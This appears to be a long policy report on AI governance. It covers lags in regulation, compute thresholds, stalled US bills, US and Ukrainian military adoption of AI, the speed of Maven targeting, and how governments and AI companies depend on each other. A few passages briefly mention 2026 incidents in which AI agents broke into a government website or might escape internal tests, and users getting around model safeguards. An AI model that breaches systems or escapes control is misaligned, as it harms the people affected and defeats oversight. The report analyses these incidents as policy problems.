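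Acting on a risk doesn't always require conclusive evidence. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, so they released the models with additional safeguards. Acting on a possibility is easier for a company than for a legislature, because a company can loosen a pointless safeguard the next month, while a parliament may need years to repeal a bad law. How long a government should wait therefore depends a great deal on whether it could more easily undo a needless rule or the harm caused by waiting. The incidents of 2026 did fairly little damage, as far as anyone has established, so governments lost little by waiting. The same behaviour in an agent with access to a hospital or a power grid might not leave them time to learn from it.

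### Compute thresholds

Lawmakers tried to get around the lack of evidence by regulating something they could measure in advance. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, and gives the developer of such a model extra duties. The operation count is a stand-in for capability. It is useful because a developer can estimate it before training ends, when there is no finished model to test.

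The stand-in worked best when capability came mainly from larger training runs. Bengio and colleagues find that improvements increasingly come from later techniques, including giving a model more computing power to work through intermediate steps before it answers. This has produced particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science.

Suppose one developer trains a model with 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so the extra duties apply. A competitor stops at 0.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> but lets its model compute 50 times longer on each hard question, and the two models solve the same problems. The EU's total includes further training before release but not the computing done to answer customers, so the competitor stays below the threshold with an equally capable product. Customers with large budgets can also buy more computation per answer after release, so a model's abilities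 are no longer fixed when it is classified. AISI faced the same difficulty when it had to cap the tokens its test models could use.

The threshold has become less useful, but it still has some value because larger training runs continue to improve models. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold or change the threshold without a new statute. These powers keep the rule current only if Commission staff notice that a smaller model has become dangerous, and regulators are short of the staff and knowledge needed to do that.

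### Where bills stall

In the US Congress, a bill normally has to pass a committee and a floor vote in each chamber. Most bills need 60 of 100 senators to end debate, both chambers must agree on identical wording, and the president can veto the result. If a bill had an independent 70% chance of passing each of five such steps, it would become law about 17% of the time. Real chances are not independent, since a popular bill does better at every step, but the example shows how a bill with broad support can still fail. By June 2026, both parties broadly agreed that Congress should set more rules for AI, but federal bills had stalled, according to WKAR's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026).

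The same obstacles also stop bills that would loosen regulation. Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's *معركة الذكاء الاصطناعي في واشنطن* (2025) recounts how supporters of the industry wanted Congress to freeze state AI laws for years, and the Senate refused. President Trump then signed an order in December 2025 threatening to sue states over such laws. When bills can be stopped at many points, existing rules tend to stay in place, and few of those rules are usually written for a new technology.

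The US Chamber of Commerce counted more than 1,000 AI bills proposed by state legislators in 2025. Some became law, including one in New York that requires large developers to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. Most states, like the federal government, have two legislative chambers and an executive who can veto bills, so this structure can't fully explain why Congress has been slow to regulate AI.

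### Fear of losing to rivals

A government may want safety rules but hesitate to adopt them first, because acting alone may slow only its own companies. If every country slowed its developers equally, none would fall behind as a result, but if each government waits for the others, none acts.

American politicians use this argument openly. An advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for Congress in Texas, praised investment in American technology as part of a race to beat China, and Gober told CNN he wanted policies to ensure America wins. Voters seem less worried. Gold cites a Gallup poll from September 2025 in which 80% of US adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. Smaller countries have a different version of the fear. According to The Straits Times, Australia's government wants American AI companies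 to invest in the country while it considers whether to regulate them further.

None of this shows how many rules the fear of rivals has prevented. A politician who opposes regulation for other reasons, such as the interests of donors, can use the argument about China because it sounds better. The argument also does not fit well with what China did.

### Is lateness a choice?

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft measures on generative AI services on 11 April 2023. It took comments for a month and issued the final text with six other agencies in July. The measures took effect on 15 August, just over four months after the draft and eight and a half months after the release of ChatGPT.

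The regulator could move fast because it built on existing data and cybersecurity laws and needed no vote in a legislature. It also had long experience of controlling online content, and the measures extended that control to chatbots. Chinese officials apparently felt the same competitive pressure as American ones, and they responded by softening the draft within months. The draft would have made companies guarantee that their training data was accurate, while the final version calls for effective steps to improve it and exempts systems that the public cannot use. Because of that exemption, the measures would not obviously have covered an agent that escaped during a company's internal tests.

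The United States can also act quickly. Anthropic launched its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models on Tuesday 9 June 2026, and by Friday the government had barred foreign nationals from using them (Avcioglu, 2026, *Anthropic in talks with Trump administration to reverse AI model restrictions*). Officials used export controls, so they needed no new law. Anthropic switched off the models for all customers while it worked out how to comply, according to IBM's *Anthropic dispute tests future of frontier AI access*.

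Three days left little time to gather evidence. Officials cited an unspecified threat to national security, and Anthropic believed they were worried that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards. In an open letter, security executives and researchers replied that other models could do the same things and asked for a more transparent and scientific process. Semafor's *Anthropic comes to Washington to meet White House officials* (2026) reports one AI platform's argument that the order might help attackers, who tend to use freely available models, by taking better tools away from defenders. If these critics were right, the government made the mistake that Bengio and colleagues associate with acting too early.

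The same administration has mostly chosen not to make binding general rules. Besides threatening the states, it relied on a voluntary accord that AI companies signed in September 2026 and that Trump called "morally binding". It went slightly further after the agent incidents. On 4 October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force to advise him on overseeing AI, and five days later the force told companies that reporting incidents was "not optional", but named no penalty for failing to report. The force has until about 1 February 2027 to make recommendations, and its head, Jay Clayton, says it is considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk (2026).

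The EU postponed its high-risk duties, by 16 months for uses such as screening job applicants. Ignorance cannot explain the delay, because European lawmakers had already noticed the risk, studied it and passed a law. The Commission argued that the technical standards companies need in order to comply were not ready. The lateness of the standards looks like inability, but the EU also chose to wait for them when the duties could have applied without them.

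Governments' choices therefore explain much of the delay in deciding. Governments facing similar technology took between three days and several years, and they were quickest when an agency already had the legal power and wanted to use it. Some of that variation reflects how a country makes law, and a society may reasonably accept a slower legislature in exchange for public debate and checks on its rulers. Governments' choices explain much less of the delay in finding out. Australia's government took the portal offline within a day of confirming the weakness, but for the 12 weeks before OpenAI's email it did not know there was a decision to make. Governments can choose to demand better information in advance, and most had not, though few people before 2026 had seen an agent break into a government website.

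### The November 2026 elections

If the US federal government is late mainly because it is reluctant to regulate AI, a change of majority in Congress should shorten the delay. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, after a campaign in which AI was an unusually important issue. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress*. The new House will include Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who led work on two of the most far-reaching state AI laws, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's AI law, lost his primary in June.

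The most immediate change is in Congress's power to investigate. The majority party controls the committees, which can address the shortage of information without a new law by demanding documents and testimony from companies. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Senator Markey, whose civil rights bill had stalled, predicted that technology executives would face a large number of subpoenas.

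A general AI law remains difficult to pass. Trump can still veto bills, and Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of each chamber. Most bills will also still need 60 votes in the Senate. The outgoing Congress had five working weeks left in the year after the election, according to The News International's *2026 US midterms likely to reshape cybersecurity, AI policy* (2026). If popular AI bills now fail in the Senate or are vetoed, the number of stages where a bill can be blocked will look like a better explanation than a lack of will in Congress.

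Local voters acted sooner, passing more than 30 measures that restrict data centres, 21 of them in Ohio, according to Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026). Some ban new centres or suspend their construction, while others only change zoning or require approval. These measures may slow the supply of computing power in some places, but they set no rules for what AI models may do.

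## Do armed forces take up AI too slowly or too quickly?

Governments are late with rules for AI, but the usual complaint about armed forces is that they are slow to use it (the adoption gap). By 2026, the US military also faced the opposite complaint, that it was using AI to select targets faster than people could properly check them. Most of the detailed evidence on both complaints comes from the United States and Ukraine.

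### Two theories of military adoption

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, set out his adoption-capacity theory, in which the speed at which armed forces take up an innovation depends on how much money it takes and how much the organisation has to change. Nuclear weapons are extremely expensive, but air forces and navies could fit them into existing units fairly easily. Aircraft carriers were expensive and also required navies to demote their battleships, and few countries have managed to copy them. A rich, old and successful military should therefore cope well with an innovation that is only expensive but struggle with one that upsets its hierarchy, even if it is cheap.

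Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, warns of an "innovation fallacy", the assumption that the country that invents a technology will gain the most from it. He argues that the ability to spread a technology matters more. On this view, American companies' lead in frontier models gives US forces little advantage until ordinary units can use the models well. A rival with slightly worse models but better-trained units could have the advantage.

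Both theories imply that some forms of military AI will spread much faster than others. A unit can adopt a browser-based chatbot at little expense and without changing its chain of command. A force of autonomous drones needs factories, new units, new training and pilots who accept a smaller role. Both theories would be less credible if the Pentagon had fielded drone swarms quickly while its office staff ignored chatbots.

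### Eight barriers to autonomous drones

Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, starts from these ideas and asks what slows military AI down in practice. His study for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, draws on his past service as a US Army aviation officer and on interviews with people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces, defence companies and universities. His case study is the autonomous drone, an unmanned system that can navigate, make decisions and carry out complex operations without human control. He identifies eight barriers and predicts how a total war against an equal opponent would affect each.

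| Barrier | Example | Likely effect of a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Object-detection models perform about 30% worse on small onboard computers than in the laboratory | More money and talent, but the hardest problems may remain |
| Cultural inertia | Army officers treated drones as helpers for helicopters | Resistance at first, then acceptance |
| Bureaucratic processes | Two offices shared the purchase of a single type of drone | Officials would cut procedures quickly |
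| Political obstacles | Congress has repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an ageing drone, the Global Hawk | Among the first barriers to fall |
| Industrial challenges | US drone makers depend on China for batteries and rare earths | Higher output, but no quick substitute for missing parts |
| Testing and evaluation | The Navy's Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, first flew in 2013 and got clearance for operations in 2019 | Faster tests, with some minimum standard of safety |
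| Integration into units | A warship captain fighting the Houthis in 2024 put off an AI software update, unsure about using it in combat | Training and doctrine would still take time |
| Human oversight | Pilots report waiting five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq, and up to an hour in Afghanistan | Some approvals would speed up, but commanders would keep their authority |

The study does not measure how many months each barrier delays adoption, and Steckler considers autonomous drones among the hardest applications of AI. The study is therefore better evidence of how the barriers work than of how slowly military AI spreads in general. His predictions about war are informed guesses, since the United States has not fought an equally powerful enemy since 1945.

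Steckler's most revealing example comes from his own branch. In 2006 an Army task force in Iraq flew drones alongside Apache helicopters, and its commander says that success rates rose from 80% to as much as 95%. From 2014 the Army tried to make such pairings permanent using the Shadow, an older drone that was slow to launch and couldn't fly in weather that Apaches handled easily. Units began leaving their Shadows at home when they deployed, yet the Army kept the programme until 2025. Steckler's squadron won an award in 2021 partly for its commitment to the pairing.

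He blames a system that promotes officers who persist and report success, and that gives junior leaders no good way to say something doesn't work. The Army was slow to see that drones could change how it fought, and then slow to drop a drone that didn't help. An order to adopt AI faster would address only the slow adoption, and might make the Army even slower to drop tools that don't help.

### The Replicator programme

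In 2023 the Biden administration launched the Replicator Initiative and promised several thousand expendable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By the August 2025 deadline, the initiative had delivered only hundreds, according to Steckler. Most of them were Switchblades, small drones that fly into their target and explode. A Switchblade costs about $100,000, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000.

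Two officials who worked on Replicator told him that procedure was a major cause. Kathleen Hicks, then the Pentagon's second-in-command, decided against a separate budget line because she wanted to move quickly without new bureaucracy. The money therefore came from the armed services, which insisted on using their existing contracts. A committee from the services chose the drones, and some of its officers may have lacked the technical knowledge to choose well. One office then managed the Switchblade drone as an aircraft, and another as a munition.

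New budget money could have taken about two years to arrive, which was as long as Hicks had for the whole programme. She avoided that wait by borrowing the services' money, but she also had to accept their procedures.

Better procedures would not have solved all of Replicator's problems. American factories could not produce cheap drones in large numbers. One manufacturer says building them in the United States costs 100 times as much as elsewhere, because US rules restrict Chinese parts in weapons. Replicator also came without new doctrine, the written guidance on how a force fights, so units received drones without instructions for using them. The program was late in delivering drones in large numbers, yet it also chose its weapon hastily. The Switchblade had performed poorly in Ukraine because early testing had not prepared it for heavy electronic jamming.

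Hardware can be fielded faster than this. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025 for LUCAS, an attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed. Less than a year later, US forces were flying it in combat against Iran. The drone was cheap and based on a proven design, so the company's success may not carry over to drones that need new AI. Nobody knows how many LUCAS drones the company could build.

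### Acquisition reform

Complaints about how the Pentagon buys weapons are much older than AI. A US Army history of attempts to reform the process between 1960 and 2009 is subtitled *An Elusive Goal*. The Trump administration has gone further than most of its predecessors. It abolished the Pentagon's slow formal process for defining what the military needs. It also gave single executives control over whole groups of related weapons, which should prevent the split responsibility that hampered Replicator. Congress added parts of two reform bills to the defence act for 2026.

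Steckler expects some of this to backfire. The old process was slow, but companies could learn from it what to build, and nothing has clearly replaced it. The Pentagon also lost about 8% of its civilian staff in 2025, so fewer people now have wider duties. Putting a single office in charge does not guarantee success either. One joint office has run the F-35 fighter programme since 2001, yet the aircraft has had more than ten years of delays and $250 billion in cost growth.

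The Pentagon found money for drones in 2023 but was still deciding three years later which organisation should fight with them, an order of events that Horowitz's theory would predict. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered a single manager for all unmanned systems in mid-2026 (Williams 2026, *Under new management*). In October he proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and a memo two months later set deadlines for working out what it would be (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). In November he also issued guidance to shorten the approval of weapons that shoot down drones (Vincent 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

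### What war changed in Ukraine

In 2022 two volunteer software engineers built an AI system that helped a Ukrainian army unit find camouflaged targets, and they fielded it within weeks, according to *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager Needs*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. The engineers worked directly with the soldiers and changed the program in response to their comments. Software projects at the Pentagon routinely take years. Ukraine had far less money than the United States but much more reason to hurry.

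Ukraine now tests and approves unmanned systems in as little as two weeks, down from one to two years before the full-scale invasion. One soldier told Steckler that his unit doesn't worry about fielding something that fails: "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." That attitude is reasonable for a drone that costs a few hundred dollars and carries no crew.

The AI that has spread most widely in Ukraine is simple. One Ukrainian start-up sells a $300 guidance module that keeps a drone on course to a target its pilot has already chosen, even if jamming cuts the radio link. CSIS estimated in March 2025 that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. If the drone itself costs $500 and 15% get through, an army spends about $3,300 for each one that arrives. With the module, each drone costs $800 but 75% arrive, so the cost per arrival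 falls to about $1,100. The army also needs only a fifth as many flights to reach the same number of targets, which saves pilots' time. Soldiers will adopt an improvement that large without a strategy document telling them to.

War has advanced full autonomy much less. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 because people still outperform the available autonomous systems. The head of one drone company said in January 2026 that people exaggerate what swarms can do. Ukraine has also tried for years to stop relying on Chinese parts, but still needs them. Its commanders resisted cheap drones at first and accepted them when the alternative was to lose ground.

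American forces might not adapt in the same way, because most of their wars are distant and don't threaten the country's survival. In Iraq, commanders asked urgently for vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs, and delays of several years led to hundreds of deaths. Even Ukraine waited about 15 months for its first F-16 fighters after the United States agreed to the transfer in May 2023, and needed several more months to use them well. Steckler therefore argues that what a military has built and practised before a war will matter much more than what it improvises once the war begins.

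### The January 2026 AI strategy

Hegseth tried to create some of that urgency by order. His AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026) directs the US military to become an "AI-first" force and to treat obstacles "as if we were at war". It requires suppliers to make their newest models available to the Pentagon within 30 days of public release, and makes this a main criterion for choosing what to buy. It also requires contracts to permit "any lawful use" of the models.

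The strategy lists testing and certification among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate, along with slow contracting, hiring and security approval. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. Hegseth accepts that haste carries risks, but judges that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He doesn't define alignment, which in AI research usually means how closely a system's behaviour matches what people intend. The strategy also gives no evidence for his judgement, which would require estimating both risks.

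Congress had issued different orders three weeks earlier. The defence act for 2026 required the Pentagon to write a cybersecurity policy for AI within 180 days and to set up a team by June 2026 to develop standards and testing procedures for AI models. Courtney (2026), a Navy lieutenant who studied how the three main services buy AI, points out in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that buyers must carry out both sets of orders at once, and that neither explains how.

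He also finds the 30-day target unrealistic under current procedures. Software needs a formal security approval, called an "authority to operate", before it can run on a military network, and all three services routinely take three to six months or longer to grant one. An Army approval for office networks doesn't cover devices in the field. The Barrier Removal Board can clear individual cases, but only after someone has already been held up.

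### GenAI.mil

Office software has spread much faster than drones. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its roughly three million military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models. It had 80,000 users at launch (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*), more than a million within two months (MeriTalk, *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*) and 1.5 million by June (Constantin, 2026). In September the Pentagon's top AI officer said that more than two million people had used it in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

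These totals measure different things. The one million figure included everyone who had ever used the platform, Constantin's 1.5 million refers to daily users, and Graham's two million covers a single week. But a tool that two-thirds of an organisation uses in a week has clearly spread. The figures come from the Pentagon, which has told officials to fund AI projects according to how much people use them and how they affect missions, so the people running the platform have a reason to count generously.

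Use of the platform seems mostly shallow. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that early users praised it for writing memos, slides and award recommendations, though some doubted it could do much more. Some also worried about false answers and leaks of sensitive information. Officials have used it to draft reports to Congress (Hale 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). This saves time, but legislators rely on such reports to supervise the Pentagon, and a confidently stated error could mislead them. Hegseth's own strategy calls for more than adding AI to existing routines, but so far two million people are mainly using it to write the same memos faster.

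New models still reached the platform slowly. According to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the Pentagon announced on 9 February that it would add ChatGPT, and the rollout came around 1 September. The wait was almost seven months, against a target of 30 days, though contract talks may account for part of it. If the time horizon of the best models doubles every four months, it more than triples in seven.

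Edwards (2026) reports in *Cameron Stanley* that the Pentagon is trying out AI agents to speed up security approvals. The agents would handle compliance paperwork that people now type out at length. This could make approvals faster without weakening the security review, as long as a person still examines the evidence behind the documents. If the agents both write and judge the paperwork, approval will mostly show that the forms are complete.

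### Where the Maven figures come from

The strongest claims about speed concern Maven Smart System, software from the company Palantir that helps US forces find and attack targets. It combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one map. AI models mark possible targets, and an operator can compare available aircraft and weapons, order a strike and watch the result on the same screen.

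According to the most widely repeated figures, computer vision raised the number of targets the Maven Smart System could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and Anthropic's Claude then raised it to 5,000. Steckler attributes these figures to an official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* traces them to an anonymous official of that agency, who told the journalist Katrina Manson, for her book *Project Maven*, that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had made it another five times faster. The agency produced computer-vision models for Maven, so the official had an interest in its success. Neither Steckler nor CSIS explains what counts as a processed target or how many of the targets were correct.

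An exercise provides somewhat better evidence. In 2023 and 2024 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. This is a hundredfold saving in staff, not a fiftyfold increase in speed. An exercise is also easier than a war, because the organisers decide what the enemy does.

In the war in Iran, US forces struck far fewer targets than the claimed targeting capacity would allow. They struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. The 38-day total averages about 340 a day, or 7% of the claimed capacity. Something else must have limited the strikes, such as the supply of aircraft and munitions, the number of targets worth hitting or the time commanders took to approve them. The CSIS paper on AI managers illustrates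 the general point with a car factory, where tripling the output of wheels produces no extra cars if engines are scarce.

Steckler adds that the bombing struggled to achieve its strategic aims, and compares the target count with the counts of sorties and bombs that misled Americans in Vietnam. The Pentagon started Maven in 2017 but made it a formal, permanently funded programme only in 2026. Claude could speed up targeting within months of its introduction because others had spent years connecting the data. A former official said in 2022 that Maven had employed 400 people a year just to label images.

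### Human judgement and over-reliance

A person needs time to judge whether a target is lawful and worth attacking. Suppose 20 people do nothing except check targets for 12 hours a day, which gives them 240 working hours in total. If the system proposes 100 targets a day, they can spend almost two and a half hours on each. At 1,000 targets they have about 14 minutes, and at 5,000 less than three. If two people must agree on every target, each has less than a minute and a half per target at 5,000. A commander can keep the longer check by adding staff or by striking fewer targets, but adding staff gives up part of the saving that makes the system attractive.

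People also check a machine's output less carefully when the machine seems reliable, which psychologists call automation bias. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later found that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that its operators had been trained to trust it. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied the problem in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, who identified aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were ordinary citizens who faced no real danger, so soldiers may behave differently. If the pattern does hold for soldiers, a quick introduction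 to AI could make them worse at spotting its mistakes.

The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026 but not published, urges caution about relying on AI output without human control, according to Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The doctrine also foresees systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas humans initiate them now, according to Bloomberg's article in NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. An attack would then go ahead unless the person monitoring it noticed a mistake and stopped it in time, whereas now an attack does not start if the person who has to start it is distracted.

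The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. This is compatible with the doctrine, whose chapter on AI describes the future. But "in the loop" can describe both an officer who studies a target for an hour and one who presses a button every three minutes. The Pentagon is investigating a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab, which Steckler says killed more than 175 children and teachers. Neither he nor Bloomberg reports that AI chose the target. To find out whether AI contributed, investigators would need records of what the system recommended and how long people spent reviewing its recommendations.

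### The rules on autonomous weapons

Pentagon Directive 3000.09 has governed autonomous weapons since 2012, and the Biden administration revised it in 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. It doesn't ban such weapons, but senior officials must review most of them before development and again before use. The deputy head of the Pentagon can waive the review in urgent cases. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

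The directive largely lets the people applying it decide what "appropriate" means. This flexibility helps because a system that shoots down missiles may have to react before a person can, while an attack near a school calls for deliberation. It also lets an official claim that very little human judgement is enough to comply. The Trump administration kept the directive when it withdrew most of its predecessor's AI policies, but a presidential memorandum of June 2026 required an update by September.

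People also disagree about which weapons count as autonomous. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) sees the lack of an agreed meaning as a critical gap and favours updating the existing definitions. Ukraine's guidance modules show how small the difference can be. A drone that loses its radio link and continues to the tank its pilot selected is not autonomous under the directive's definition, because a person chose the target. If a software update lets the same drone switch to a second tank because the first has already burned out, the drone has selected a target itself. The hardware is unchanged, but a reviewer who inspected the drone before the update would have inspected a non-autonomous weapon.

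Legal reviews face the same difficulty. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges its parties to check whether a new weapon would break international law. The United States has not joined the protocol but conducts similar reviews under its own policy. These reviews work well for a missile that stays the same for 20 years, but when a model changes every few months, somebody must decide which updates are large enough to need a new review. Reviewing every update would probably put the 30-day target out of reach, while reviewing none would soon leave armed forces using a version that nobody has checked.

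### Testing, training and doctrine

Steckler reports that in May 2025 the Pentagon cut its operational testing office's staff by nearly 74% and budget by 80%. Two former directors of testing warned that troops could receive "shiny new tools that fail when it matters most". Testing continues because the services run most tests themselves, but the cuts weaken the central office that checks whether those tests are demanding enough. Federal law still requires field tests of weapons under realistic combat conditions, and the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive that law, but a much smaller office now has to supervise more new systems.

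Some testing is wasteful. Courtney describes an AI system that the Air Force has certified to predict failures in aircraft engines. If the Navy wanted to adapt it for ships' turbines, its testers would start again and would not have to read the Air Force's results. Each service sets its own standard for how much evidence is enough, so one cannot simply trust another's certificate. A shared standard would save months and lose very little information, because the Navy would only have to test what is different about ships.

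Training is uneven too. The US Army's new course for operators of small attack drones lasts three weeks, while Ukrainian soldiers say that a pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective in combat. Doctrine and organisation also lag. Maven now plays a central part in the Pentagon's plan to link the sensors and weapons of all the services. According to CSIS, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found in April 2025 that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide this effort and had not set concrete goals or tracked progress towards them. The GAO also found that the services were duplicating work and knew little about what the others had learned from their experiments.

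Rules for office use of AI are also catching up with its adoption. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that the Pentagon's procedures for writing software with AI took effect on 8 September 2026. By then GenAI.mil had been open for nine months, and its users had built more than 100,000 custom agents.

### Which delays are worth keeping

American forces are therefore too slow in some respects and too quick in others. Software that fits existing routines has spread within months. Autonomous hardware is years behind what was promised, as are the doctrine and organisation needed to make it useful. Testing and legal review have trouble keeping up with the software, and the Pentagon has cut part of its testing capacity. This pattern supports Horowitz and Ding, who would expect cheap tools that require little organisational change to spread first.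 It also means that the forces have narrowed the adoption gap for software partly by widening the rule gap.

The case for speed is strong where soldiers are dying for lack of equipment, as they were in Iraq, or where an opponent adapts every few weeks. Russia gained an early advantage in drones controlled through fibre-optic cables while Ukrainian leaders hesitated. The Pentagon's top AI officer, quoted by Graham, argues more broadly that slowing AI development would amount to "unilateral disarmament". Whether that is true depends on what rivals do and on whether the systems work, since a military does not necessarily gain anything by fielding an unreliable system before its opponent does.

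Rushing development can also delay adoption. The US missile defence system THAAD began tests in 1995, three years after its contract, and failed them for years. Its manufacturer told Congress that it failed because of rushed development and poor quality control, and the first unit entered service only in 2008. The military also rushed out the M-16 rifle, which then jammed in combat in Vietnam. Soldiers may also leave a system unused if they don't trust it, as the warship captain did with his software update. Proper testing can therefore speed up adoption.

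A delay is useful mostly if somebody learns something from it. Nobody learns anything while an application sits in a queue, two offices argue over one drone, or the Navy repeats tests that the Air Force has already done. Field trials under jamming, legal reviews, and exercises in which operators have to catch the system's mistakes all produce knowledge that the force will need. How much of that knowledge is worth waiting for depends on how serious a failure would be. Ukraine can test a cheap drone by using it, whereas Steckler thinks an advanced autonomous aircraft may deserve years of evaluation.

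Targeting software fits neither model well. Its developers can update it as quickly and cheaply as a chatbot, and the Pentagon's rules encourage buyers to treat it that way. But a later update can't undo the harm if an error kills people in a building that nobody meant to attack.

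## How do governments and AI companies depend on each other?

Private companies built the models on GenAI.mil and the language model in Maven, and the Pentagon has little of its own to replace them with. A former senior US official told CNN that the military's internal AI tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", according to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*. The companies also need things that only governments can provide.

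### What each side provides

Companies supply governments with models and engineers who can adapt them. They also supply most of what officials know about new risks, and a good deal of advice on writing the rules. Their owners and executives donate to political campaigns.

AI developers need government contracts, but they also need governments' help to build data centres, which require land, planning permission and a great deal of electricity. OpenAI has joined the US Department of Energy, SoftBank, Nvidia and others in a venture to build a data-centre complex on federal land in Pike County, Ohio, according to Truthdig's *Data Center Group Spent Millions to Influence Ohio Election*. The plans include a 9.1-gigawatt gas-fired power plant, larger than any now operating. Elsewhere, local opposition had blocked or delayed dozens of AI projects by July 2026, according to Brookings' *Data center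 backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026). President Trump has defended the industry, as Levy (2026) reported in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*.

Governments also control exports and can restrict or delay products. The US government decides which countries may buy Nvidia's best chips. In June 2026 it restricted Anthropic's two newest models, later lifting the limits, and reportedly asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, according to Kommersant's *FT*, a Russian summary of Financial Times reporting. Joseph Hoefer, who works for a lobbying firm, says in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) that "no single playbook covers" AI, which he compares to semiconductors, power grids, defence procurement and social media all at once.

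Government approval also has commercial value. In PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025), Tony Samp, a lobbyist whose clients include OpenAI, calls the US government a "gigantic potential customer" and "a public validator" of new technology. If a bank's executives are nervous about an AI model, they may be reassured to learn that the Pentagon uses it for classified work.

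### A small customer with large powers

In 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI awards of up to $200 million each. Anthropic's covered two years, so it was worth at most $100 million a year on average. In May 2026 the company's run rate, meaning its recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was over $47 billion, so the award was worth at most about 0.2% of its annual revenue.

The Pentagon may well spend much less than $200 million, because that figure is a ceiling. Poulson found in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed amid degradation of transparency* that the Pentagon had committed only about $2 million of OpenAI's award, or 1% of the maximum. OpenAI had received more from a separate $3.5 million contract with US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch.

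The $47 billion is uncertain too, because a run rate is not booked revenue and assumes that a good month will repeat for a year. The 0.2% also leaves out other agencies, and contractors who use Claude for government work. Still, the Pentagon's share of Anthropic's revenue has clearly fallen. Poulson cites a Financial Times report, sourced to an investor, that Anthropic's projected annual revenue was $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $19 billion in March 2026. The same $100 million would have been 1.1% and 0.5% of those figures. The share fell by about four-fifths in roughly five months, while the award's ceiling stayed the same.

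Traditional defence contractors depend much more on government than frontier AI developers do. Lockheed Martin made about 73% of its $71 billion in 2024 sales to the US government, and it couldn't replace that customer with commercial buyers, who have no use for F-35s. It will therefore put up with slow procedures and intrusive audits that a frontier developer could avoid by turning down government work.

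But the US government also has legal power over AI companies. The June 2026 restrictions led Anthropic to switch off two models for every customer, which a buyer providing 0.2% of its revenue could not have achieved through spending alone. The government has lost much of the influence it had as a customer but kept its legal power, so officials may be tempted to use legal threats where they would once have negotiated over price and terms. Countries without their own frontier developers have less of both kinds of influence. They are small customers, and their main threat is to close their markets, which would deprive their own firms and agencies of the models.

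### The trade-off between competence and control

Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, theorise that a government wants the most capable private experts it can find, but also wants to control what they develop and who else gets it. It can't maximise both, because highly capable companies are hard to control and tight control reduces the independence and efficiency that made them worth hiring.

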